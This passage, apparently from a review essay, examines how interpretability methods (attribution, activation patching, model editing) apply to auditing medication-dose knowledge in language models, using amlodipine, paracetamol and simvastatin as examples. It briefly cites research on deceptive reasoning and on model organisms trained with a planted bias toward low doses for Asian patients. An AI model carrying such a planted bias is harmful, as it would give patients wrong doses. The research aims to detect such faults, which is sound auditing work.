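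Suppose the model gives the tokens of "5 mg once daily" probabilities of 0.80, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95. A neuron that raises "once" from 0.60 to 0.90 adds 0.41 to the score, but one that raises "5" from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 0.17. The search would therefore rank the neuron that affects the wording above the neuron that affects the dose. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reduces this problem by subtracting the score of a wrong answer from the score of the right one. If the wrong answer is "10 mg once daily", most of the effect of "once" cancels, because the word is about equally likely after either dose.

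Teacher forcing can also make a wrong answer look nearly right. Suppose the correct answer is "5 mg once daily", but the model would write "10 mg once daily" on its own. When the correct answer is supplied token by token, the model gets "5" wrong and then predicts "mg", "once" and "daily" correctly. A metric that counts matching tokens would score this at 75 per cent, although the model's own answer is double the intended dose. The supplied tokens may also change how the model works out the rest. In *Reason to Rote*, giving a model the correct first digit of a sum switched it from a memorised answer to a computed one.

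Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the usual tests overstate the success of editing methods. They took general trivia questions that three models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and tested each edit in two ways. The usual test feeds the model the right answer token by token, stops at the end of that answer, and counts how many tokens the model predicted correctly. The realistic test adds an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops naturally, and has another language model judge the result. Average success was 95.6 per cent on the usual test and 38.9 per cent on the realistic one.

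In Llama-3-8B, ROME fell from 98.7 to 69.1 per cent, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, fell from 99.9 to 1.8 per cent. GRACE did badly mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then added something false. A medical equivalent would be "5 mg once daily, increasing to 50 mg". The usual test misses this error because it only checks the output up to the point where the right answer would have ended. Yang and colleagues changed several things between the two tests, but they attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and this early stop.

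### An epilepsy study with the answers in the prompt

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 epilepsy abstracts and applied activation patching to sentence-length medical answers. For each question, Bahador built a clean input ending with the right answer and a corrupted input ending with a wrong one, then patched activations from the clean input into the corrupted one. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens, both measured at the last position of the input.

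By that position the model has already processed the whole answer. The score therefore measures which answer's words the model would be more likely to generate after the answer has ended, so a model that tends to repeat itself would score well even if it contained no information about epilepsy.

Bahador concludes that definitions are localised and associations are distributed. The evidence is that patching the final output layer restored 100 per cent of the preference for a definition, while patching the first feed-forward layer restored 56 per cent for an association. But patching the final output restores the clean result for any question, because no later step can change it. The 56 per cent also doesn't follow from the study's own formula, which gives

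$$\frac{0.43 - (-0.34)}{0.76 - (-0.34)} = \frac{0.77}{1.10} = 0.70$$

A third result, 13.6 per cent recovery from a "convolutional layer", is the share that the patch failed to recover, so the recovery was 86.4 per cent. GPT-2 has no convolutional layers in the usual sense. "Conv1D" is a software library's name for GPT-2's ordinary weight matrices, and the size given matches the first matrix of a feed-forward block. The study shows results for only two questions and reports a significance level (p < 0.01) without describing the test. It doesn't show where GPT-2 stores knowledge about epilepsy, and it gives no reason to expect that a drug's definition and its dose would behave differently.

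### Scoring only the dose

A researcher can avoid scoring "once" and "daily" by writing the start of the answer and reading the model's probabilities where the number has to come next. After "The usual adult starting dose of amlodipine is", the researcher can compare "5" with "10", whatever style the model prefers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses this kind of readout, comparing the logit for the bracket that opens a citation with the logit for a full stop at a chosen point in a longer text. To reduce noise, the study used only examples that share one template and in which the clean and corrupted runs clearly prefer opposite tokens.

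Supplying the opening of the answer keeps the arithmetic of single-token attribution, but it removes the model's choice of how to answer. Without that opening, the model might respond to a patient's question with a range, or ask about liver disease first. The supplied opening rules out both and prompts the model for the textbook number, so a test that uses it could pass a model that recommends 5 mg to every patient.

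Hedged answers are also harder to test because they can contain two doses. When the model writes the "5" in "amlodipine 2.5 to 5 mg", the words "2.5 to" are already in the context. It could then produce the 5 from only two facts, that ranges go upwards and that amlodipine tablets come in 2.5, 5 and 10 mg. The first number in a range is therefore better evidence of recall than the second.

*The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, scores whole sentences rather than single tokens. It adds up each attention head's estimated effect over every token in the sentence, because no single token was known to be the important one. To patch between sentences of different lengths, it extends the shorter text and matches tokens by position. With "5 mg once daily" and "Typically 2.5 to 5 mg", this would pair "5" with "Typically" and "mg" with the start of "2.5", so the patch would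 put information about the dose in the wrong place.

### Sampling answers, and having another model mark them

The researcher can also let the model write freely, say 20 times, find the dose in each answer and average the attribution scores:

$$\overline{\text{Attr}}(n) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Attr}_i(n)$$

Here $\text{Attr}_i(n)$ is neuron $n$'s score for the dose tokens in the $i$-th answer. The scores of neurons that matter for only one phrasing should average out. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) applies a related idea to patching. For open-ended tasks without a correct answer, it uses the model's own sampled response as the reference. A drawback is that the method explains whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes.

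Averaging also hides real differences between answers. Suppose 12 of the 20 answers give 5 mg, five give a range and three only advise the user to ask a doctor. Leaving out those three limits the study to cases where the model gave a dose. Combining the ranges with the single numbers may identify neurons for amlodipine's doses in general instead of its usual starting dose.

Running time is also a problem. QRNCA takes about 40 seconds per prompt on its original hardware. If each sampled answer took as long, 20 answers to one drug question would take about 13 minutes, and 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions would take more than nine days.

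The most natural fix is to have a second model, the judge, check whether the dose in the free text is right. A judge can accept both "5 mg once daily" and "Typically 2.5 to 5 mg" as consistent with the label. But its verdict on finished text gives no gradient with respect to the first model's neurons, so the judge can't rank 352,000 of them. It can only check a shortlist, by marking the answers the first model writes after the researcher silences each group of neurons.

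Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, asked people to judge passages written by edited and unedited models. When they rated qualities such as consistency from 1 to 7, their agreement was only 0.348, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to about 0.65 when they only had to decide whether a passage supported, contradicted or left open a given statement. A judge of dosing answers should therefore get narrow questions, such as "Does this answer give 5 mg once a day as a usual starting dose for adults?"

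Even a perfect judge cannot determine why an answer changed. If silencing 15 neurons makes the model refuse to discuss doses, the judge will record a missing dose, even though those neurons may have stored no information about amlodipine.

### Teaching a model a whole paragraph

Model editing has a similar problem. ROME's single vector at a single position may be enough to produce "7.5 mg", but it would have to control all of the hundred or more tokens in a drug label's dosing section.

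In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of long answers to general questions and an editing method, UnKE. UnKE changes all the weights of one layer, including attention, and edits at the last token of the question. After each edit to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the researchers measured how closely the model's answer resembled the new text, then asked separate questions about the individual facts in that text. All scores are out of 100.

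| Method | Similarity to the text | Similarity, question reworded | Facts right when asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76.5 | 74.3 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 75.9 | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 88.1 | 84.6 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 99.6 | 93.1 | 42.5 |
| New text in the prompt, no edit | 86.8 | 85.2 | 94.6 |

A model edited with UnKE could recite the new text almost perfectly but scored less than half on questions about its content. Such a model might reproduce amlodipine's entire dosing section on request and still give the wrong dose for someone with cirrhosis. Putting the text in the prompt would be by far the best method in the table for a patient, but Deng and colleagues compare it to "cheating" because it leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged.

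They also argue that models don't store knowledge in particular layers, because MEMIT worked about equally well wherever they applied it. This doesn't follow, because an edit can succeed at a site that never held the old fact.

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *AnyEdit* that MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse once the new text exceeded 30 tokens. Their own method, AnyEdit, splits the text into chunks and edits the model at the end of each chunk so that it produces the next one when given the question and all the earlier chunks. On the benchmark of Deng and colleagues, AnyEdit raised the word overlap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers and the new text to 93.0. MEMIT reached 30.5, only slightly above the unedited model's 23.7. On a harder set of altered facts, AnyEdit's overlap fell from 95.9 on the original questions to 46.5 on reworded ones.

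Chaining the chunks together may make later facts harder to recall on their own. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that after an edit with a text containing several facts, models recall the later facts less accurately. It attributes this to the model learning each fact together with the text before it. Someone who asks about liver disease does not first state the standard adult dose, so the model lacks the text that came before the fact in the edit. A method designed to break this dependence raised editing success by 25.6 per cent.

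Later work has mostly refined how to split edits into chunks and apply many edits in sequence. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) places chunk boundaries where the text becomes hard for the model to predict, instead of after a fixed number of tokens. *ManiEdit* (2026) deals with long series of such edits. It is unclear whether any of these methods work because they locate a site first. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) corrected several faults in how earlier studies had set up fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then outperformed the specialised methods on batches of edits, and its average lead grew from 6.78 to 10.80 per cent as the batches got larger.

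Editing a single fact can also cause errors in long answers. Rosati and colleagues changed single facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and had the edited models write one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. A rating model, trained on GPT-4's ratings, scored the articles from 1 to 7. With the editing method ROME, Llama-2-7B-chat's score for including the new fact in the tower article rose from 2.2 to 5.4, but its score for keeping the other facts right fell from 3.5 to 1.9. Putting the new fact in the prompt instead gave scores of 4.7 and 3.4, respectively.

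Some of the failures would be alarming in a medical answer. One edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. An edited medical model might similarly give amlodipine's new maximum as 7.5 mg and advise an increase to 10 mg two sentences later. Another edit was meant to change a French writer's birthplace to Russia, but the model instead described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. The usual short tests would give little warning of such failures, because their correlation with the long-form scores was at most 0.17. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edits often rely on shortcuts, which questions containing a negation can expose. For example, an edited model might answer "7.5 mg" even when asked which dose is *not* the maximum.

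### Three reasons for a hedge

A model may write "Typically 2.5 to 5 mg" because it hasn't learned the dose, because the right dose varies, or because its training rewarded cautious wording. Each cause needs a different repair, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which one applies.

Forcing the model to name one number helps separate them. In this invented example, the researcher supplies the opening "The starting dose is" and records the model's probabilities for 2.5, 5 and 10 mg, using all the tokens of each number.

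| Reason for the hedge | Patient not described | Healthy 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |
| The dose varies | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 |
| Training taught caution | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 |

The last row is easy to recognise because the model hedges in free text but gives a firm answer when pressed. The other two look alike unless the prompt describes the patient, and sometimes even then. For a frail 84-year-old, a well-informed model could reasonably remain split between 2.5 and 5 mg, and an ignorant model could show the same split, so the auditor needs the label to tell them apart.

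The reason for the hedge also determines what a localisation experiment would find. Patching between the brief and chatty versions of the question would trace the choice of style. Replacing "amlodipine" with an invented drug name would trace a mixture of the signal that the drug is familiar and the stored information about it. Changing the patient from healthy to frail would trace how the model adjusts the dose. A researcher who looked only for neurons that turn "Typically" into "5" could find style neurons and report them as the site of the dose.

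### Signs of uncertainty inside the model

Researchers have found internal signals related to each kind of uncertainty except the medical one. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons", which change how confident a model is with little direct effect on which token it favours. These neurons lengthen the residual stream vector by writing to it in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The model rescales the vector to a standard length just before computing the logits, which shrinks the parts that determine them.

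If "5" has a logit of 7 and "10" a logit of 5, halving both leaves "5" in first place, but it is now 2.7 times as probable as "10" instead of 7.4 times. Knowledge attribution could give a neuron that rescales logits this way a large score, positive or negative, for the amlodipine question, though the neuron contains nothing about amlodipine. The logit difference also halves, so it would not expose the mistake. Checking whether the neuron has the same effect on unrelated questions would expose it.

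In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models and found some features that were active on names the model could recall facts about and others that were active on names it couldn't. Switching on an "unknown" feature could make the model refuse to answer about a famous person, and switching on a "known" one could make it invent facts about someone who doesn't exist. For drugs, a signal like this would be useful but coarse, because a model can have learned a lot about amlodipine without learning its dose in liver disease. Recognising the name might also make the model more likely to guess.

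In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in a model's activations that controls how much uncertainty the model expresses. Pushing the activations along this direction made answers more or less hedged. Hedging correlated only moderately with how much the meaning of the model's answers varied across samples, a common measure of whether the model knows the answer. This supports treating a cautious style and real ignorance as separate.

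These three studies used general text, trivia, and names of people, places, films and songs, not medical questions. The nearest medical evidence is from Vankadaru and colleagues. Their probes predicted wrong exam answers fairly well, but their interventions did not reliably correct them. No one seems to have looked inside a model for the difference between "I don't know this dose" and "this dose depends on the patient", which is probably the most important distinction for a prescriber.

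### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For amlodipine, a model might write, "Adults usually start on 5 mg once daily. Frail patients may start on 2.5 mg. This patient is healthy, so 5 mg," and then give "5 mg once daily" as its final answer. By then the dose is already in the context, so attention can copy it. Patching at the final answer would find the components that copy the dose, as it could in a model that had read the dose on a label.

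Editing the reasoning text is a quick test of whether the model copies its final answer from that text. If the researcher changes both mentions of 5 mg to 10 mg and the final answer becomes 10 mg, the answer depends on the text. Any recall from the weights must then have happened earlier, probably just before the first mention of the dose. But that position varies between runs, and the first number a model writes may be one it later rejects.

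*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) avoids having to choose a token position. It patches only while the model reads the prompt, then lets the model reason and answer, removes the reasoning and scores the final answer. Patching during the later steps would have pasted activations saved from the prompt onto every new token. The study covers instruction-following in models of four sizes, with 215 cases where the outcome had flipped. For a dose, this design would capture the effect of everything between the question and the answer, but it couldn't separate the steps. If a patch changes 5 mg to 2.5 mg, the model may have recalled a different dose or come to a different view of the patient.

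A finer method is to patch a single step while the model is writing. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) takes two runs of the same prompt, one correct and one hallucinated, copies the activation at one layer and step from the correct run into the hallucinated one, and lets the model continue. It also patches in the opposite direction and includes controls to check whether any change at all would have the same effect. Repeating this at successive steps of the reasoning about amlodipine could show when the model becomes committed to a dose. It would not show where the dose came from, since the activation at that step may already carry a number that earlier layers or tokens supplied.

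An auditor with a list of candidate neurons could silence them in one run only while the model reasons, and in another only while it writes the final answer. If the dose changes only in the first run, the neurons may help with recall, and the final answer is probably copied from the reasoning. If the dose changes only in the second run, the neurons are more likely to help with copying the dose or wording the answer. The auditor would have to repeat both runs with random sets of neurons, because small disturbances can add up when any group is silenced for several hundred tokens of reasoning.

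## Do the methods work when the right dose depends on the patient?

Most of the questions so far have had the same answer for every patient, but a doctor is more likely to paste in a record with the patient's age, weight, liver tests and current tablets and ask what to prescribe. The model can recall the dose from its weights, copy it from the record, or compute it from a rule and the patient's details. All three routes end in a number, so attribution and patching will return a result whichever one the model used, but the meaning of that result depends on the route.

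### A dose that no one has to store

The official US label for intravenous paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, gives children aged 2 to 12 a dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every six hours. For a child who weighs 20 kg, that is

$$15 \text{ mg/kg} \times 20 \text{ kg} = 300 \text{ mg}$$

A model can work out that a 20 kg patient's paracetamol dose is 300 mg by multiplying the weight by 15 mg per kg, without having stored that answer. A search for the neurons behind "300" may therefore find neurons that do arithmetic, and silencing them might equally impair the model's answer to a question about the price of 20 tickets at 15 dollars each.

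Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. Some of the same features are active in texts with no explicit sum, for example when the model has to predict the year of a journal volume. Multiplying a dose per kilogram by a patient's weight may work differently, but the parts involved are probably just as general.

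Amlodipine has no such formula. Liver disease makes 2.5 mg an option instead of the usual 5 mg, and the model has to have learned both numbers. "Cirrhosis" works as a switch between stored values, whereas a child's weight is an input to a calculation. The paracetamol label includes a switch as well, because patients aged 13 or over get a fixed dose once they reach 50 kg:

$$\text{dose} = \begin{cases} 15w \text{ mg} & \text{if } w < 50 \text{ kg} \\ 1{,}000 \text{ mg} & \text{if } w \geq 50 \text{ kg} \end{cases}$$

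A teenager who weighs 49 kg gets 735 mg, and one who weighs 50 kg gets 1,000 mg. A model that only multiplies weight by 15 mg/kg would give the second teenager 750 mg.

Before looking inside the model, an auditor can change one detail of the prompt to see which route it probably took.

| Route | Example | Change to the prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Amlodipine for a healthy adult | Weight from 70 to 80 kg | Still 5 mg |
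| Copied | "Takes amlodipine 10 mg" in the record | The record's 10 becomes 5 | 5 mg |
| Computed | Paracetamol for a 20 kg child | Weight from 20 to 23.4 kg | 351 mg instead of 300 mg |

The last row uses an odd weight because "20 kg" and "300 mg" may appear together in enough textbooks for a model to have memorised the pair. Wrong answers can also help show how a model arrived at a dose. The UK's National Health Service doses paracetamol syrup by age band, with 240 mg for ages 4 to 5. A model that answers 240 mg for a five-year-old who weighs 20 kg has probably recalled the age-band dose instead of using the formula.

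Even a successful intervention on a calculation can mislead an auditor about what the model represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a search in three general models for the part of the activations that represents whether a sum is correct. The researchers found a subspace that could steer wrong predictions towards right ones. On new examples, however, a probe of that subspace predicted the model's own verdict perfectly but the true verdict no better than chance. A "safe dose" direction found by the same method might likewise represent only the answer the model is about to give, rather than whether the dose is safe.

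### Tracing a rule instead of a fact

If a model computes a dose, an auditor might look for the rule it uses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, applied causal tracing to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. They wrote each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance, such as "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is", with 9 as the answer. For the tracing, they added noise to the rule's name.

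| Model | Peak for formulas and descriptions | Peak for instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Around layers 3–5 | Around layers 12–14 |
| Llama-3-8B | Around layers 7–9 | Around layers 15–16 |

If dosing rules followed this pattern, the layers that matter most when a model outputs "15 mg per kilogram" would differ from those that matter most when it outputs "300 mg" in reply to a parent. An auditor who located the rule by prompting the model for it could then be looking in the wrong layers for the child's dose.

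I doubt that the middle-layer peak reflects a calculation, although Wang and colleagues associate those layers with computation. In their own example, the strongest effects were at "mean", the last token of the rule's name. The numbers 3, 9 and 27 come later in the prompt, so the activations at "mean" cannot contain any arithmetic on them. Those activations more likely carry information about the rule that later tokens use. The noise is another reason for caution, because Zhang and Nanda saw a clear middle-layer peak nearly vanish when they swapped words instead of adding noise.

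The editing results give tracing more support. Wang and colleagues edited formulas and descriptions in the early layers and instances in the middle ones. Qwen2-7B then applied the new rule to numbers correctly 64.6 per cent of the time, against 39.9 per cent with MEMIT. It scored 87.6 for consistency across the three forms, against 19.6 with MEMIT, which edited only one form at a time. Most of that gain in consistency had little to do with location, because editing all three forms in the usual fixed layers already raised the score to 82.5.

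Choosing layers by tracing seemed to help with instances. Moving separate updates from the fixed layers to the traced ones raised the score on numerical questions from 50.6 to 63.9 per cent in Qwen2-7B and from 35.5 to 40.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B. Earlier studies had found tracing a poor guide to where to edit, so this result is evidence in its favour. A stronger test would have been to swap the two ranges, editing instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones.

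None of the 200 rules is medical, and Wang and colleagues excluded any that were "heavily conditional", as most dosing rules are. The paracetamol rule depends on age and on a weight threshold, has a daily maximum, and doesn't apply in severe liver disease. Someone would have to repeat the tracing on rules like this before using the layer ranges for medicine.

A hospital might also put its own dosing rule in the prompt, as a few worked examples. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* tested how Llama-3.2-3B represents a general task it has to infer from examples. Probes identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy, but replacing the activation at any single position never transferred the task in any of the 28 layers. The researchers conclude that the model spreads the task over many positions. Patching one token of the hospital's examples could therefore have no effect even when the model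 is following the rule.

### What models do with a patient's details

Patient details change models' medical answers fairly often, including when they should not. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which adding demographic details changed 20.3 per cent of six models' answers to MedQA questions. It also cites audits in which swapping the patient's gender flipped between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of emergency triage decisions in five proprietary models. Some of these flips may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

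*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how models represent such patient characteristics. The researchers asked models to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general model, described 94 per cent of patients with multiple sclerosis as female, compared with about 76 per cent in US studies. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98 and 64 per cent.

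To find where the model represented gender, they ran it on "The patient is Male" and copied the feed-forward output at "Male" into the run that described a patient. They tried every layer and token, and scored each patch by how far it closed the gap to certainty:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p^*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "Male" before the patch and $p^*$ the probability after it. If a patch raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94, or 0.5. The best site was layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. Patching there made every patient male, as long as the researchers at least doubled the size of the copied activations. Results for multiple sclerosis varied across three other general models.

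| Model | Male before | Male after patching one layer | Male after enlarging the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 10% | 96% | 96% |

Race was harder to change. In OLMo-7B, patches had an effect at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer had less effect than it had for gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better. In OLMo-2-32B, patching one layer produced the intended race in 26 per cent of hepatitis B cases, and patching a window of layers did so in 78 per cent. Llama was an exception, since one enlarged patch reached 66 per cent.

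These experiments are good evidence that changing one layer can be enough to change the gender a model gives a patient, but weaker evidence that the model stores gender in that layer. An activation at twice its normal size may override whatever the model had inferred, much as an edit can override an old fact without removing it. The prompts also didn't state the patient's gender, whereas a medical record usually does. Ahsan and colleagues did find that patching gender influenced clinical predictions such as a patient's risk of depression, which is closer to a prescribing decision. The equivalent experiment for a dose would copy activations from "The patient has cirrhosis" into the amlodipine question and check whether 2.5 mg became more likely.

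A patient's details, like a dose, may be readable from the activations without affecting the answer. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) distinguishes the representation of demographic information from its causal effect. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found a similar gap between the two in Mistral-7B on a general task, predicting how different groups respond to surveys. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2 per cent of their error. The clearest causal pathway was for a kind of identity that the model represented poorly. For the kind it represented best, no single-layer pathway remained significant after statistical correction.

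*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for wording associated with men or women. Probes detected this wording best at layer 5, and patching changed the output most in layers 0 to 7. However, the effect, measured by how far the output probabilities shift, fell only from about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22. Some of the early effect is also expected, because patching early layers partly recreates the other prompt.

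A planted bias would be a better test of whether any of these methods can detect a problem with doses. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to have such biases, including a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. An auditor who knows the tendency is there could check whether patching finds the path from "Asian" to the lower dose. The path alone would not prove bias, though, because the association is wrong as a general rule but correct for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug whose US label recommends a 5 mg starting dose for Asian patients.

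### Tracing one patient's prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses attribution graphs to trace what contributed to one answer, rather than mapping a fact across many prompts. The researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with an approximate version built from features that people can often interpret. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph describes the computation for that prompt only.

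One of their prompts describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name one other symptom to ask about. Its answer, visual disturbances, is sensible because they are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The prompt never mentions pre-eclampsia. In the graph, features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and other findings feed into features for pre-eclampsia, which promote its remaining symptoms. Features for rival diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, are active too. The researchers tested the graph by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in the real model. Visual disturbances became a less likely answer, and the model switched to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnoses. The model therefore seems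 to have used a diagnosis it had not written down.

A graph of this kind for a patient with cirrhosis could show whether the liver disease influences the choice of 2.5 mg, which a list of "amlodipine neurons" cannot show. But the method has large gaps. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to the liver tests and not to the allergy list. The approximate version also leaves part of the computation unexplained. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. A second patient, with both cirrhosis and kidney failure, would need a new graph.

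### When the record contradicts the weights

Patient records contain outdated doses. Until the FDA limited simvastatin to 20 mg for patients on amlodipine in 2011, such a patient might well have taken 40 mg, and an old note may still list that combination. If the note is in the prompt, its 40 mg dose conflicts with the 20 mg limit stored in the weights of a model trained on current labels.

The right number depends on the question. The answer to "What dose does the note give?" is 40 mg, and the answer to "What is the most she should take?" is 20 mg. If the limit changed again after the model was trained and someone pasted in the new label, the prompt would contain the current limit and the weights an outdated one. A model is therefore unsafe if it always answers from its weights or always copies from the prompt.

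Experiments on general facts suggest that attention heads play an important part in settling such conflicts. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. The models' answers depended strongly on how often the country and the false city appeared in the training data. Some heads promoted the memorised answer and others promoted the one in the prompt. By changing the strength of a single head, the researchers could make a model follow the prompt up to 88 per cent of the time.

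Li, Chen and Tong (2025) later found, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, that some of the most influential heads contribute to both the remembered answer and the answer in the context, so heads can't be divided neatly into memory heads and context heads. Turning such a head down to stop a model from copying the 40 mg could also weaken its memory of the 20 mg limit. The dose example is also harder than the capital example, because "London" is plainly false, while a record of 40 mg is a true statement about the past and the model has to take the date into account.

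QRNCA would miss these attention heads. It might correctly identify neurons that promote 20 mg as the simvastatin limit while the heads copy 40 mg into the answer.

### How far a map from bare questions carries over

The available maps come mostly from prompts that don't describe a realistic patient, such as Khwaja and colleagues' two-choice questions and Marinescu and colleagues' overdose prompts.

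Such a map is most likely to carry over when the record describes an ordinary adult and gives no dose, and the model is asked for the standard one, because the model then has to recall the same stored number as in the bare question. The change in wording could still bring in different neurons. If the model only has to copy a dose from the record, the map is probably irrelevant. If it has to compute the dose from the patient's weight, the map could at best cover the "15" in 15 mg per kilogram. Liver disease is the hardest case to judge, because a map of the standard dose might be accurate and still omit the step that should replace that dose.

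An auditor can test this by using the amlodipine question alone to find neurons, then silencing those neurons while the model answers from four different patient records.

| Record | Correct answer | Expected effect if the neurons supply the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult, no dose given | 5 mg | Answer becomes less reliable |
| Same adult, asked which dose the note lists | The listed dose | None |
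| Adult with cirrhosis | 2.5 mg, as an option | Uncertain |
| 20 kg child who needs paracetamol | 300 mg | None |

If all four answers get worse, the neurons probably deal with numbers or medical text in general. If only the first gets worse, the map still holds after one change of context, for one drug. The cirrhosis row has no firm prediction because nobody has established whether a model retrieves 5 mg and then adjusts it, or produces 2.5 mg directly.

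## What can an audit conclude from localisation?

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model's advice is right, not which neurons produce it. For a drug fact, the auditor is likely to ask whether the model has learned it, whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, whether the answer is out of date, whether someone has tampered with it, whether a correction or deletion worked, and whether the recommended dose changes with the patient's group. Testing the model's answers is the first step for all of these questions. Looking inside the model adds most when checking a correction or deletion and may help detect tampering, but it adds little for the other questions.

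### Known facts, rewording and patient groups

A model that gives 10 mg as amlodipine's usual starting dose, instead of 5 mg, has failed the test whatever its activations contain. A probe may still help explain the failure, as probes did when models misjudged which of two numbers was larger. If a probe trained on other drugs recovers 5 mg from the activations, a different prompt might elicit the right answer. If the probe does not recover it, supplying the drug's label is the safer repair.

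Localisation can suggest which wordings to add to an audit. If the neurons found with "amlodipine" have no effect on questions about "Norvasc", the auditor has a reason to ask more questions that use the brand name. Localisation can't replace testing more wordings, because searches with different wordings of the same fact mostly found different neurons.

An auditor can test whether a patient's sex or ethnicity alters the dose the model recommends by changing that detail in the prompt and comparing the answers over repeated runs. Patching may then show where in the model the detail has its effect, but not whether the difference in dose is a mistake.

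### Out-of-date guidance

Locating the neurons that promote a recommendation does not show whether the recommendation is current. Neurons that promote the old 40 mg dose of simvastatin for patients on amlodipine could look just like those that promote the current limit of 20 mg, so an auditor needs a current drug label to tell which is out of date.

Models also struggle to apply new guidance when it is in the prompt. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines, including 152 changes to doses or schedules. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically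 important part of the change. These are the results for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, incorporated more than a fifth of the changes only partly or not at all. Two doctors marked 300 answers and found a similar pattern. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong.

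The test of full incorporation is strict. The prompt asked for a concise answer, and Qwen3-4B did worse when the new recommendation was longer, so it may have failed in some cases because it left out details for brevity. Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent, but full incorporation barely changed.

The models had the new evidence in the prompt, so these scores do not measure how outdated their weights are. Zeng and colleagues examined only the answers, so they could not identify the cause inside the models. Patching could test whether the model copies parts of the old recommendation from the prompt, which is one possible cause. An auditor could compare runs with and without the old recommendation and look for the components that carry its dose into the answer.

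### Poisoned training data and altered weights

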